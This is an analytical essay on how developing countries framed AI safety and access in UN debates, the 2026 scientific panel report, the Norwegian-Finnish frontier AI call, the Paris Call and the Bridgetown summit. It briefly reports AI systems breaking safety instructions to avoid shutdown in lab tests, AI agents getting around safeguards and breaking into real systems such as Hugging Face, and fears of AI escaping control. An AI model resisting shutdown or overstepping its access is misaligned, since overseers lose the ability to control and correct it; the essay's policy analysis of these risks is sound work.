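In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States drafted and more than 120 countries co-sponsored. It calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and encourages testing before developers release a system. It recognises that developing countries face particular difficulties in keeping up with the technology, and urges others to help them get access to it. The dangers it describes include discrimination, wider digital divides and slower progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.

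China led a second resolution in July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors. This one is almost entirely about capacity-building, through training, joint research and technology transfer on terms that both sides accept. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China had an interest in that phrase because the United States was restricting its access to advanced chips, but it also suited countries that worried about losing access too.

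The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither is legally binding, and both leave out military AI. A government could support both without accepting any limit on what it built or bought, so the long lists of co-sponsors are fairly weak evidence of how much those governments cared about safety.

The Global Digital Compact, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, went further by promising a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting open to all UN members, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to suggest options for voluntary funding of capacity-building, taking into account a proposal for a global AI fund. The compact commits governments to identifying risks and keeping people in control of technology, but it does not say who would suffer most if they failed.

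Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that set up the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly approved both in August 2025. A month earlier, it had adopted a resolution about AI in Central Asia. Tajikistan, a lower-middle-income country, proposed that resolution and chose sustainable development as its subject.

### Three days at the Security Council

South Korea put AI on the Security Council's agenda on 24 September 2025, and so many governments wanted to speak that the debate ran into a third day. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript of the opening session. Before developing countries spoke, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, made the case for taking catastrophic risk seriously by describing three dangers: concentrated power, malicious use, and AI that operates irreversibly outside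 anyone's control.

The table groups four statements by the reason for concern each country stressed, though most countries gave more than one.

| Country | In its own words | Main reason | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | Countries like it are "vulnerable to unintended consequences" | Greater vulnerability | Global rules, and accountability for malicious use |
| India | Access for development "must not be restricted" | Unequal access | Benefits for all, especially developing countries |
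| Algeria | Africa rejects becoming a "lab rat" | Sovereignty | Control over its data, investment and protection from cyberattacks |
| Indonesia | "Humans must stay in command" | Military use | Human control over force, and shared technology |

Nepal came closest to making the full vulnerability argument by linking low resilience to a need for international rules. In the United Nations transcript of the third day, its representative listed poor infrastructure, weak institutions and dependence on foreign platforms. The representative said countries like Nepal could be sidelined and harmed without global norms on safety, fairness and accountability. But Nepal did not mention frontier models or ask their developers for anything specific.

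Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, divided the country's worries into sovereignty, security and development. He also complained about Africa's tiny share of the world's data capacity. Another concern was that foreigners would use Africans as lab rats for testing AI, especially for military and security purposes. That harm would be unequal, but it would come more from a lack of political power than from a lack of hospitals or backups.

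Trinidad and Tobago made the plainest claim of greater vulnerability. Its foreign minister said that the dangers of unregulated military AI "are magnified" for a small island developing state. The country calls itself developing, but the World Bank classes it as high-income, so it falls outside the definition used here. Venezuela said that inequality and the technological divide made developing countries more vulnerable, and it asked for technology, training, predictable funding and an end to sanctions. The World Bank had not assigned Venezuela to an income group at the time because reliable data were lacking.

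Other speakers described more specific weaknesses. Bangladesh said false stories spread fast in such a densely populated country and can have serious consequences offline. Yemen's vice-president warned that AI could worsen instability in countries with long-running wars, and accused the Houthi movement of already using it for propaganda. Kenya said countries without their own experts were exposed to espionage and manipulation, and called helping them a matter of "shared security" rather than charity.

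Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered in the wake of every critical invention, according to *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the United Nations' summary of the first day. His examples were the ships that carried enslaved Africans abroad and the gunpowder that killed Africans in later wars. In both cases more powerful people used a technology against them, so the comparison supports worries about concentrated power and weapons better than worries about an accident in an American laboratory.

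### Requests for safety

Some developing countries asked for measures against severe risks, but they did not base these requests on their own vulnerability. In the most ambitious example, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the second day, Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider "red lines" against AI that improves itself repeatedly, copies itself without human help or assists in making weapons of mass destruction. These are central concerns of frontier AI safety. Martínez presented them as threats to international peace and security, which would give rich countries the same reason to act.

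Morocco suggested copying the approach of Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires governments to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI might help against the kind of misuse that could start a pandemic. The Maldives, which described AI as a "pathway to survival", first asked for computing power, safe models and cheap finance for small islands. It also wanted independent audits of high-risk systems.

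Developing countries occasionally raised the risk of losing control of AI. Belarus quoted its president's warning that AI able to teach itself could doom humankind. Egypt discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a very broad range of abilities, and said that people had a collective responsibility to design it ethically. Neither suggested that poorer countries would suffer more, and Armenia said that the security of smaller states was "equally at stake".

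Most of the debate was about weapons, as one would expect in the Security Council. Brazil and Malaysia concentrated on reports that Israel had used AI to choose targets in Gaza, and Malaysia called for immediate action against Israel. Pakistan worried that AI would leave nuclear-armed states less time to prevent a war. Many speakers wanted a person to make every decision to use lethal force. Testing a commercial chatbot before its release would do little about most of these serious dangers.

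China responded by offering developing countries 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy. The United States took a different approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected international control of AI and called concern about "so-called existential risk" an obstacle to progress. Russia complained that the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits had left out most of the world. Most countries had indeed been left out, but Russia also had its own interest in moving the talks to bodies where it had more influence.

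### The place of safety in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in the series that began at Bletchley to be held in a developing country. At a Security Council debate the previous September, India had said that the summit would show what AI could do for inclusive growth, and had warned against stigmatising technologies.

The summit's declaration followed these priorities. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States and China. "Secure and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside skills, access for social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. The safety text refers to voluntary industry measures, technical solutions, suitable policies, and a planned shared collection of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. It does not repeat the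 Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophe.

Proposals on access were more concrete. The declaration took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, intended to make basic AI resources cheaper and easier to get. At the summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That would be roughly 40 cents for each of the more than 6 billion people in those countries, enough to train officials and buy some shared computers but not to close the gap in data centres.

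Some companies at the summit also promised to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural settings. This could make models safer in the places that Ireri and colleagues worry testers neglect, and would also make them more useful there. The promise was voluntary and did not commit any company to hold back a model that did badly in the tests.

Safety was therefore a much smaller part of the New Delhi meeting than of Bletchley. Part of the difference comes from who chose the subject and who attended, because Bletchley was a small meeting that Britain had called specifically to discuss frontier risks.

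### A scientific panel that described both problems

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel has 40 members, who do not speak for their governments. About two fifths of them are from developing countries. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

The report covers both catastrophe and inequality. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It says that beginners may be able to use AI to cause harm in biotechnology, hacking and finance, and that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

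The panel found that institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models released in 2025. Developers build and test their models in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The panel argues that access alone will not fix this inequality, because a country can use foreign models while losing control over their standards and safeguards.

The report also calls the global South "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has less resilience and less capacity to limit the damage. No earlier text from the UN talks had made the vulnerability argument so directly. But the claim is a single sentence, supported by one source, in a passage about the concentration of AI development. It covers misuse and does not address whether loss of control would be worse for poorer countries.

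Another passage supports Ireri and colleagues' point about testing in local languages. Models produce unsafe answers more often in languages with little digital text to learn from, and their safeguards may not fit local habits. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A safeguard designed for English speakers with bank cards could easily miss such a scam, though it would have to be enormous to count as a catastrophe.

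The panel also acknowledges that there is little evidence. Research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, and economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal jobs. The claim that the global South is more vulnerable may be right, but researchers have studied those countries least.

Access and safety can conflict over open models, because developers cannot withdraw them and anyone can remove their safeguards. The panel adds that a government using an open model can keep sensitive data in the country, but the developer cannot see or stop misuse. It considers closing this safety gap important. Its mandate bars it from recommending policies, so it does not say whether governments should restrict open models in the meantime.

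The two people who spoke for developing countries' concerns at the launch stressed different problems. Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. According to the United Nations, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. News coverage varied in the same way. Euronews' *Window to control AI is closing and it could widen inequality* (2026) emphasised the gap between rich and poor countries, while Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) put the extreme risks in its headline.

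### Newcomers in Geneva

The panel presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The dialogue's agenda covers safe AI and gaps in capacity, and one of its two chairs must come from a developing country. It produces a chairs' summary rather than a treaty, so countries could make requests there without accepting obligations in return.

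Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before. He probably meant dedicated talks on governing AI, since all 193 UN members had agreed to the 2024 resolutions and dozens of developing countries had spoken in the Security Council. The number is close to the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. If most of the 111 came from that group, the dialogue included nearly all of the excluded countries.

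Attendance met one of the demands developing countries had made since 2023. It did not give them computing power, and a two-day meeting with so many participants leaves each only a few minutes to speak. Attendance also does not show that the newcomers were worried about catastrophe, since a government might send a diplomat to Geneva mainly to ask for training or investment.

### How often was access the main complaint?

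The Security Council debate is the best place to compare the two complaints because so many governments explained their positions in their own words. The table sorts 39 statements from that debate, 38 by low- or middle-income countries other than China and one by Venezuela. A statement counts under access if the speaker complained about unequal access to AI or asked for help closing the gap. It counts under vulnerability if the speaker said AI would do more harm to their own country, or to poor or fragile countries in general.

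| Complaint | Statements |
|---|---|
| Unequal access only | 20 |
| Both | 4 |
| Greater vulnerability only | 2 |
| Neither | 13 |

Unequal access came up in 24 of the 39 statements and greater vulnerability in six. Some cases are debatable. Mexico, for example, mentioned biases that affect countries with less technology, which could count as an unequal harm. But several other borderline cases would also have to count as unequal harms to change the overall pattern.

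Only Kenya, Nepal, Sierra Leone and Venezuela made both complaints, and all four asked for training, technology or other help with capacity. Bangladesh and Yemen, which made only the second complaint, were mainly worried about disinformation and armed groups. None of the six asked for tests of frontier models before release or for limits on the pace of AI development.

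## What did developing countries say and sign in autumn 2026?

In autumn 2026 the dangers of frontier AI became a central topic at several international meetings, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa joined mostly rich countries in asking for tighter control of the technology. No government took on a legal obligation. The speakers from developing countries quoted by news agencies mainly wanted a bigger role in writing the rules.

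Governments and their partners published three documents in these months:

| Document | Date | Backing by late November | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 32 countries and the European Commission | Testing, incident reporting and perhaps a new international institution |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 17 or 18 countries and 10 or 11 AI developers | Common tests and published results |
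| Bridgetown Call to Action | 23 November | A summit with more than 250 participants | More investment in AI capacity in the Global South |

### 128 speeches in New York

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders in September 2026, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, later said 135 leaders had mentioned AI, up from three in 2017, Global Issues reported. He was describing the whole week of meetings around the speeches, which may explain the difference.

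Many of these speakers must have come from developing countries. Roughly 130 UN members are low- or middle-income, so even if all 66 speeches that left out AI came from that group, about 60 developing countries would still have mentioned it. But the count includes any mention of AI, whether the speaker feared an engineered pandemic or wanted a data centre.

Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it does harm. His question about who bears the risks is close to the vulnerability argument, but he did not claim that poorer countries bear most of them.

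Days before the session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. During the week he compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both, according to Dunya News. The comparison is fair on responsibility, because most poorer countries emit little carbon and train no frontier models. It is weaker on harm, because nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, whereas scientists can already measure much of what climate change does to poorer countries.

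President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". In September he hosted American technology executives, who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). Developing countries that wanted enforceable rules for American developers were therefore unlikely to get them from the White House.

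### Congo's minister at the Security Council

France chaired the Security Council in September, and on the 23rd it held the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The case was easier to make because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and, on the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach to reporters in New York.

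Fewer developing countries had a chance to speak than in the three-day debate of 2025, because this meeting was a briefing, where normally only the Council's 15 members and invited experts speak. Apart from China, the low- and middle-income members were Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia. Nepal, which came closest to making the full vulnerability argument in 2025, was not a member.

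Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, rejected the role of "mere users" for developing countries and objected to their receiving standards that they had too little part in writing. She warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. A government that expected no harm from AI could still object to rules that others wrote for it, so her complaint does not depend on Congo being more vulnerable than France.

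Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. All four agreed that the speed of AI development creates risks and makes regulation difficult, according to the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). They spoke amid warnings that AI might soon improve itself and escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

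Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. Bengio said no country could contain the risks alone, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Without a common definition, a company that reports every attempted break-in would look worse than one that reports only successful ones, and a ministry in Ghana could not tell whose agents behaved better.

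Altman wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share news of threats and weaknesses. These could help poorer countries a great deal if the organisers admitted them and they had staff who could act on a warning. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI for biological weapons, and evaluation systems that would let states assess for themselves what frontier models can do.

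### Washington and Beijing disagree about global rules

At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and for giving development and safety equal weight.

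The Center on International Cooperation describes these as opposite positions. They are far apart on how much governments should do together, but they may be closer on the pace of development, because Fu's formula of equal weight for development and safety does not require anyone to slow down. The formula is also easy for developing countries to support, since they would not have to choose between faster adoption and stronger safeguards.

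France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, went further than either. He wanted AI's abilities to grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control them, and governments to write the rules together at the UN. Britain's foreign secretary said countries would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place. Russia wanted each government to decide on its own controls. It also wanted international talks to work by consensus, which would let Congo block a rule it disliked but would let the United States do the same.

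The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, can veto them. The United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. An agreement between two governments gives Kenya or Bangladesh no right to a warning, even if an incident affects them.

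### What Norway and Finland asked for

Two days before the Council met, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including the two founders, had signed by then, along with the president of the European Commission. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

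1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution to set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

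The first demand would be a significant change if governments enforced it. However, it is addressed to companies, which can promise to test their own models but cannot make their competitors do the same without a government mandate. The third demand is more ambitious but vaguer. The signatories do not define the thresholds, and bringing states together would not by itself delay a release.

The signatories also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Read literally, this is a modest aim, because a rule that left Kenya as far behind as before would meet it. The second demand would do more for developing countries, since it would help them judge models as well as use them. But the signatories do not propose a budget for this help or name the governments that would provide the experts.

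The signatories call for action because AI systems have recently got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and because scientists and executives fear development is moving too fast. These reasons apply to Norway as much as to Kenya. The signatories do not claim that poorer countries would suffer more, so a government could sign without accepting the vulnerability argument.

William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only African leaders among the first signatories. Kazakhstan, Moldova, Türkiye, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Australia, Canada and a large group of European countries. No one from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at this stage. Of the ten developing countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, only Kenya and Türkiye were first signatories, and India, Brazil, Indonesia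 and Nigeria were among those that had not signed.

The call remained open, and 32 states had joined by 20 November, according to Gill. Signing did not require them to pass a law or spend anything, but it did put them at odds with the United States over the third demand. A signature is therefore somewhat better evidence of concern about frontier AI than support for the 2024 UN resolutions, which the whole Assembly adopted without a vote.

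### The Paris Call brings in the companies

In November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another meeting, which produced the Paris Call. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six signatories, all high-income countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

Ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Their signatures are the Paris Call's main advantage over the Norwegian and Finnish call, which only political leaders and the European Commission had signed at its launch. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first ten. Four people from research and campaign groups signed too, including Bengio.

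More governments joined quickly. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November. Three days later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. One more of each may have signed in between, or the two men may have counted differently.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that acts with too much autonomy or escapes control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include safety tests, benchmarks and risk assessments.

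Published results could help a government that cannot afford its own testing institute. For example, an official in Malawi choosing a model for a health service could compare several that foreign experts had tested in the same way. But the exception for sensitive findings probably covers many of the results that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as how a model could help someone make a pathogen. The tests might also miss faults that appear only in Chichewa or on an unreliable connection. The signatories want an existing international network for AI measurement to make testing methods accessible in more regions, which would help catch such faults.

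They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that the responsible national authorities have written or recognised. Independent evaluators would check the models under those authorities' supervision. The word "recognised" could help small countries, because a regulator in Nairobi could accept a good Canadian standard instead of taking years to write its own. But the promise would add little in a country with no regulator and no standard.

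Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they could sell in a market. This would work much better for the European Union, with about 450 million people, than for Barbados, with fewer than 300,000. Barbados might still benefit if companies sold the same tested model everywhere, but not if they kept a less carefully tested version for countries without such a rule.

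### Why the UN took AI safety to Barbados

On 23 November Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, but more than 250 took part (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). They came from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The organisers left out military uses of AI and set aside one roundtable for access, inclusion and language, because developing countries feared missing the benefits. They planned no negotiated text, and the meeting produced nothing binding.

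Before the summit, Gill argued that many governments were unprepared, citing the gap between rich and poor countries in computer incident teams. He said these governments lacked the means to test models from abroad or deal with a break-in. The gap supports only the point about break-ins, because a country could have good incident teams but nobody who could evaluate a frontier model. It is therefore a better argument for building resilience than for any particular limit on developers.

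Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed with an interviewer that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said of the power to stop using a model, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

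A kill switch would be most useful for systems the government had bought. If a foreign model that cleared cargo for the customs service began approving forged documents, the government could immediately revoke the model's access to government computers, and a contract could require the supplier to cooperate. But cargo would then pile up unless officials had another way to clear it, so the right to switch off a model is much less useful to a country without a backup.

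It would not help the hacked bank if the agent was running on a company's computers in California and no one in Barbados had bought it. It also would not stop someone from using a downloaded open model. Compensation would be more relevant to the bank, but a small country would struggle to collect from a company with no property there. When Canada sought payment for the Soviet satellite's debris, a treaty already made the launching state liable, but no comparable treaty covers AI agents.

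Mottley also complained that small states often have no chance to influence rules that affect them. Wagner had made much the same complaint in New York. Mottley thought it was already late to rein in the concentration of power, and that only governments willing to legislate could do it.

### A framework within a year

Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. When he spoke to reporters at the end of the summit, he asked them more cautiously to "begin discussions" on one. He wanted it to include:

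- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support to help every country put these into practice.

Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres accepted that no single approach would suit everyone, but he wanted evaluations that governments could compare, common terminology and lessons from serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). For example, Singapore and Rwanda might set different rules for medical chatbots but use the same test to measure how often the chatbots give dangerous advice. Rwanda could then rely on Singapore's results for English and spend its own money on testing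 in Kinyarwanda.

He also told reporters that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Following that principle would sometimes mean delaying a model, but his list for the framework contains no rule about pace, and he said he did not want to stop innovation. Independent evaluators could find a model dangerous without having the authority to keep it off the market.

A year is a tight deadline by UN standards. The scientific panel's first report came almost two years after world leaders promised to create the panel. Guterres's term ends in December, before the deadline, and governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor that people needed to control AI properly to keep control of their world.

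Guterres also worried that power, which he said used to shift between countries, was now moving from states to a few companies and individuals. He called this "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and said that institutions from the 1940s, including the UN, were poorly equipped to deal with it. If he is right, governments of rich countries are losing influence too, but they still have larger markets and more experts with which to resist.

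### Is building AI capacity a safety measure?

Guterres repeated his New Delhi proposal for a global fund. A UN-backed capacity-building network already has 27 centres of excellence across five regions, about one for every seven UN members. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building. As in its July report, the panel drew attention to AI's weak performance and safety in many languages, and it stressed the value of local testing.

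In such tests, asking for capacity and asking for safety are largely the same thing. A team in Kingston that found a model giving dangerous medical advice in Jamaican Patois could warn local hospitals at once. But if the model ran on a foreign company's servers, the team would still have to persuade the company to fix it.

The summit's own document was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, a request focused on development. Participants also supported human control of frontier models, a position closer to the Norwegian and Finnish call. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Finnish transport ministry described the main message as careful,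 human-centred development and a more even sharing of the benefits.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought AI was in some ways moving faster than safety measures, but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. These views are compatible, since existing tools can spread without new frontier models. Microsoft has a commercial interest in faster adoption because it sells AI and the computing power to run it.

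Mottley said safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that could not understand or regulate AI could not protect its people. This is a good argument for training regulators and testing the systems a country uses. It is less convincing when the threat is an engineered virus or an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad, because Barbados could have excellent AI regulators and still depend on what developers in other countries did.

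## Did the argument persuade governments?

There is little sign that the vulnerability argument has changed any developing country's position on frontier safety. None of the poorest countries were among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call, and the reasons the call gives apply equally to rich countries. Barbados is probably the argument's closest thing to a success, but the World Bank classes it as high-income.

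### What would count as persuasion

A government can repeat an argument without believing it, or agree with it because it held the same view all along. To count as persuaded here, a government should meet three conditions:

1. It supports a measure on frontier models, such as mandatory testing, that it did not support before.
2. It gives its own greater vulnerability as the reason.
3. It accepts some cost, such as a lost investment, slower access to new models or a quarrel with an ally.

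The third condition matters because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data centre project in Kenya. Kenya would have risked losing that money if it had refused to approve the project until the companies agreed to report large training runs.

This strict test will miss some cases. The argument may convince ministers who never say so in public. Others may prefer to talk about the danger to the whole world, since that wins more allies than talking about the danger to their own countries.

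### Support rose with income

The table sorts the 20 countries that launched the call in September 2026 by their World Bank income groups from July 2025. Ethiopia and Venezuela had no income group at the time. The names come from the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

| Income group | UN members | Share of UN members | First signatories | Share of signatories | Share of the group that signed |
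|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 33% | 15 | 75% | 23% |
| Upper-middle | 53 | 27% | 4 | 20% | 8% |
| Lower-middle | 49 | 25% | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Low | 25 | 13% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The four upper-middle-income signatories were Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye, and the lower-middle-income one was Kenya. Türkiye was close to the high-income line, and if it crossed that line, the developing countries' share would fall.

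If vulnerability had driven support, the poorest countries should have been well represented, but they were absent. Their absence alone is only moderate evidence, because 20 UN members picked at random would include no low-income country about one time in twenty. The shortage of developing countries as a whole is much harder to attribute to chance, because a random pick would include about 13 of them and there were five.

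Twelve more countries had joined by 20 November. Even if all twelve were developing countries, developing countries would make up 53% of the signatories, below their 66% share of UN members. But if several of the twelve were low-income, the poorest countries could look much better represented.

Small diplomatic staffs may explain some of the gap. A foreign ministry with three people covering the whole UN may not have time for a statement about AI in the busiest week of the year. But Iceland, with about 400,000 people, was one of the first signatories. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Somalia, all low-income, were members of the Security Council, which was about to hold a meeting on the same subject. Their diplomats presumably knew about the issue, but none of the three countries signed at the launch.

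A bigger problem is that nobody outside the two sponsors' governments knows which countries the sponsors asked to sign. The Finnish-language announcement from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), says the signatories come from different parts of the world. If the sponsors wanted that spread, they may have approached only one or two well-known African leaders. If nobody asked Malawi, its absence from the launch isn't evidence of its views.

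Not signing the call is also weak evidence that a government was indifferent. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed a day after the launch. But France was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

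Developing countries made up 36% of the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, 33% at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and 25% at the launch of the 2026 call. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by frontier AI that helps non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons. Nine of them were developing countries, according to the list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each host or sponsor chose whom to approach, so the decline may mean little. But if the argument had been winning governments over, most of the nine would probably have signed the 2026 call too, and only Kenya and Türkiye did.

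### Kenya had signed before

Kenya is, on the surface, the best example of a government that the argument persuaded. It is a lower-middle-income country, it signed the call, and it was one of the few countries to raise developing countries' greater vulnerability at the Security Council in 2025.

But Ruto's signature in 2026 hardly changed Kenya's position on frontier models, which was already three years old. Kenya had endorsed both the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and in November 2024 it became the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. The Paris Call's signatories now want to use that network to spread testing methods.

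Kenya has also worked hard to get help. In 2025 it led negotiations on AI and data for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future*. That September, Kenya and Saudi Arabia held an event in New York on funding AI capacity-building (Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*).

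Ruto's agenda a year later was similar. allAfrica's *Ruto Takes Kenya's Agenda to Unga 81* (2026) lists AI alongside energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, health and farming as interests he was expected to promote. In his speech to the General Assembly two days after the launch, he complained that the equality of states does not extend to the Security Council, and called the financial system "built for another age" (allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026)). A president who thinks a few powerful countries make too many of the world's decisions has a reason to want international oversight of AI, whether or not he expects Kenya to suffer most.

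Signing could have harmed Kenya, because the White House opposes global rules on AI and Kenya relies on access to the American market, but no obvious harm followed. In the same week, Ruto met the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and by Ruto's account they welcomed the extension of the American law that lets many African goods in duty-free. They also discussed AI in health, education and banking, and how to govern it responsibly, according to allAfrica's *Ruto, Rubio Discuss Trade, Ai and Regional Security During New York Talks* (2026).

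### A first signature from South Africa

South Africa signed the call, though it had endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text. However, it was not among the countries that met at Bletchley, so its absence from the earlier texts may reflect who was invited more than its views.

Before 2026, South Africa mostly treated AI as a development issue. When it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2025, it set up a task force on AI, data and innovation for sustainable development. It also used the Johannesburg summit that November to promote an AI initiative for Africa. These priorities fit the call's second demand, for access to expertise and evaluation in every region, better than mandatory testing.

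The call does not give vulnerability as a reason. South Africa's relations with Washington were already bad after the Trump administration boycotted the Johannesburg summit, so Ramaphosa's decision to sign was unlikely to make them much worse.

The first six governments to sign the Paris Call in November did not include Kenya or South Africa, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Five of the six had also signed the September call. The Paris Call makes more specific promises about testing and publishing results, so signing it would be slightly better evidence of commitment. But its launch followed a meeting in Paris, and governments may again have been missing because they were not invited.

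### Barbados fits best

Mia Mottley made a version of the vulnerability argument long before she applied it to AI. Her Bridgetown Initiative, begun in 2022, seeks cheaper finance for countries exposed to climate disasters, including some whose incomes are too high for the usual concessional loans. She argues that a hurricane can ruin a small island even if its people are well off in an ordinary year.

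In 2026 Mottley used similar reasoning about AI, and her demands for compensation and a kill switch would directly affect frontier developers. Barbados also took on a burden by hosting the summit, and it risked losing suppliers who might decide that such a small market was not worth the conditions she wanted.

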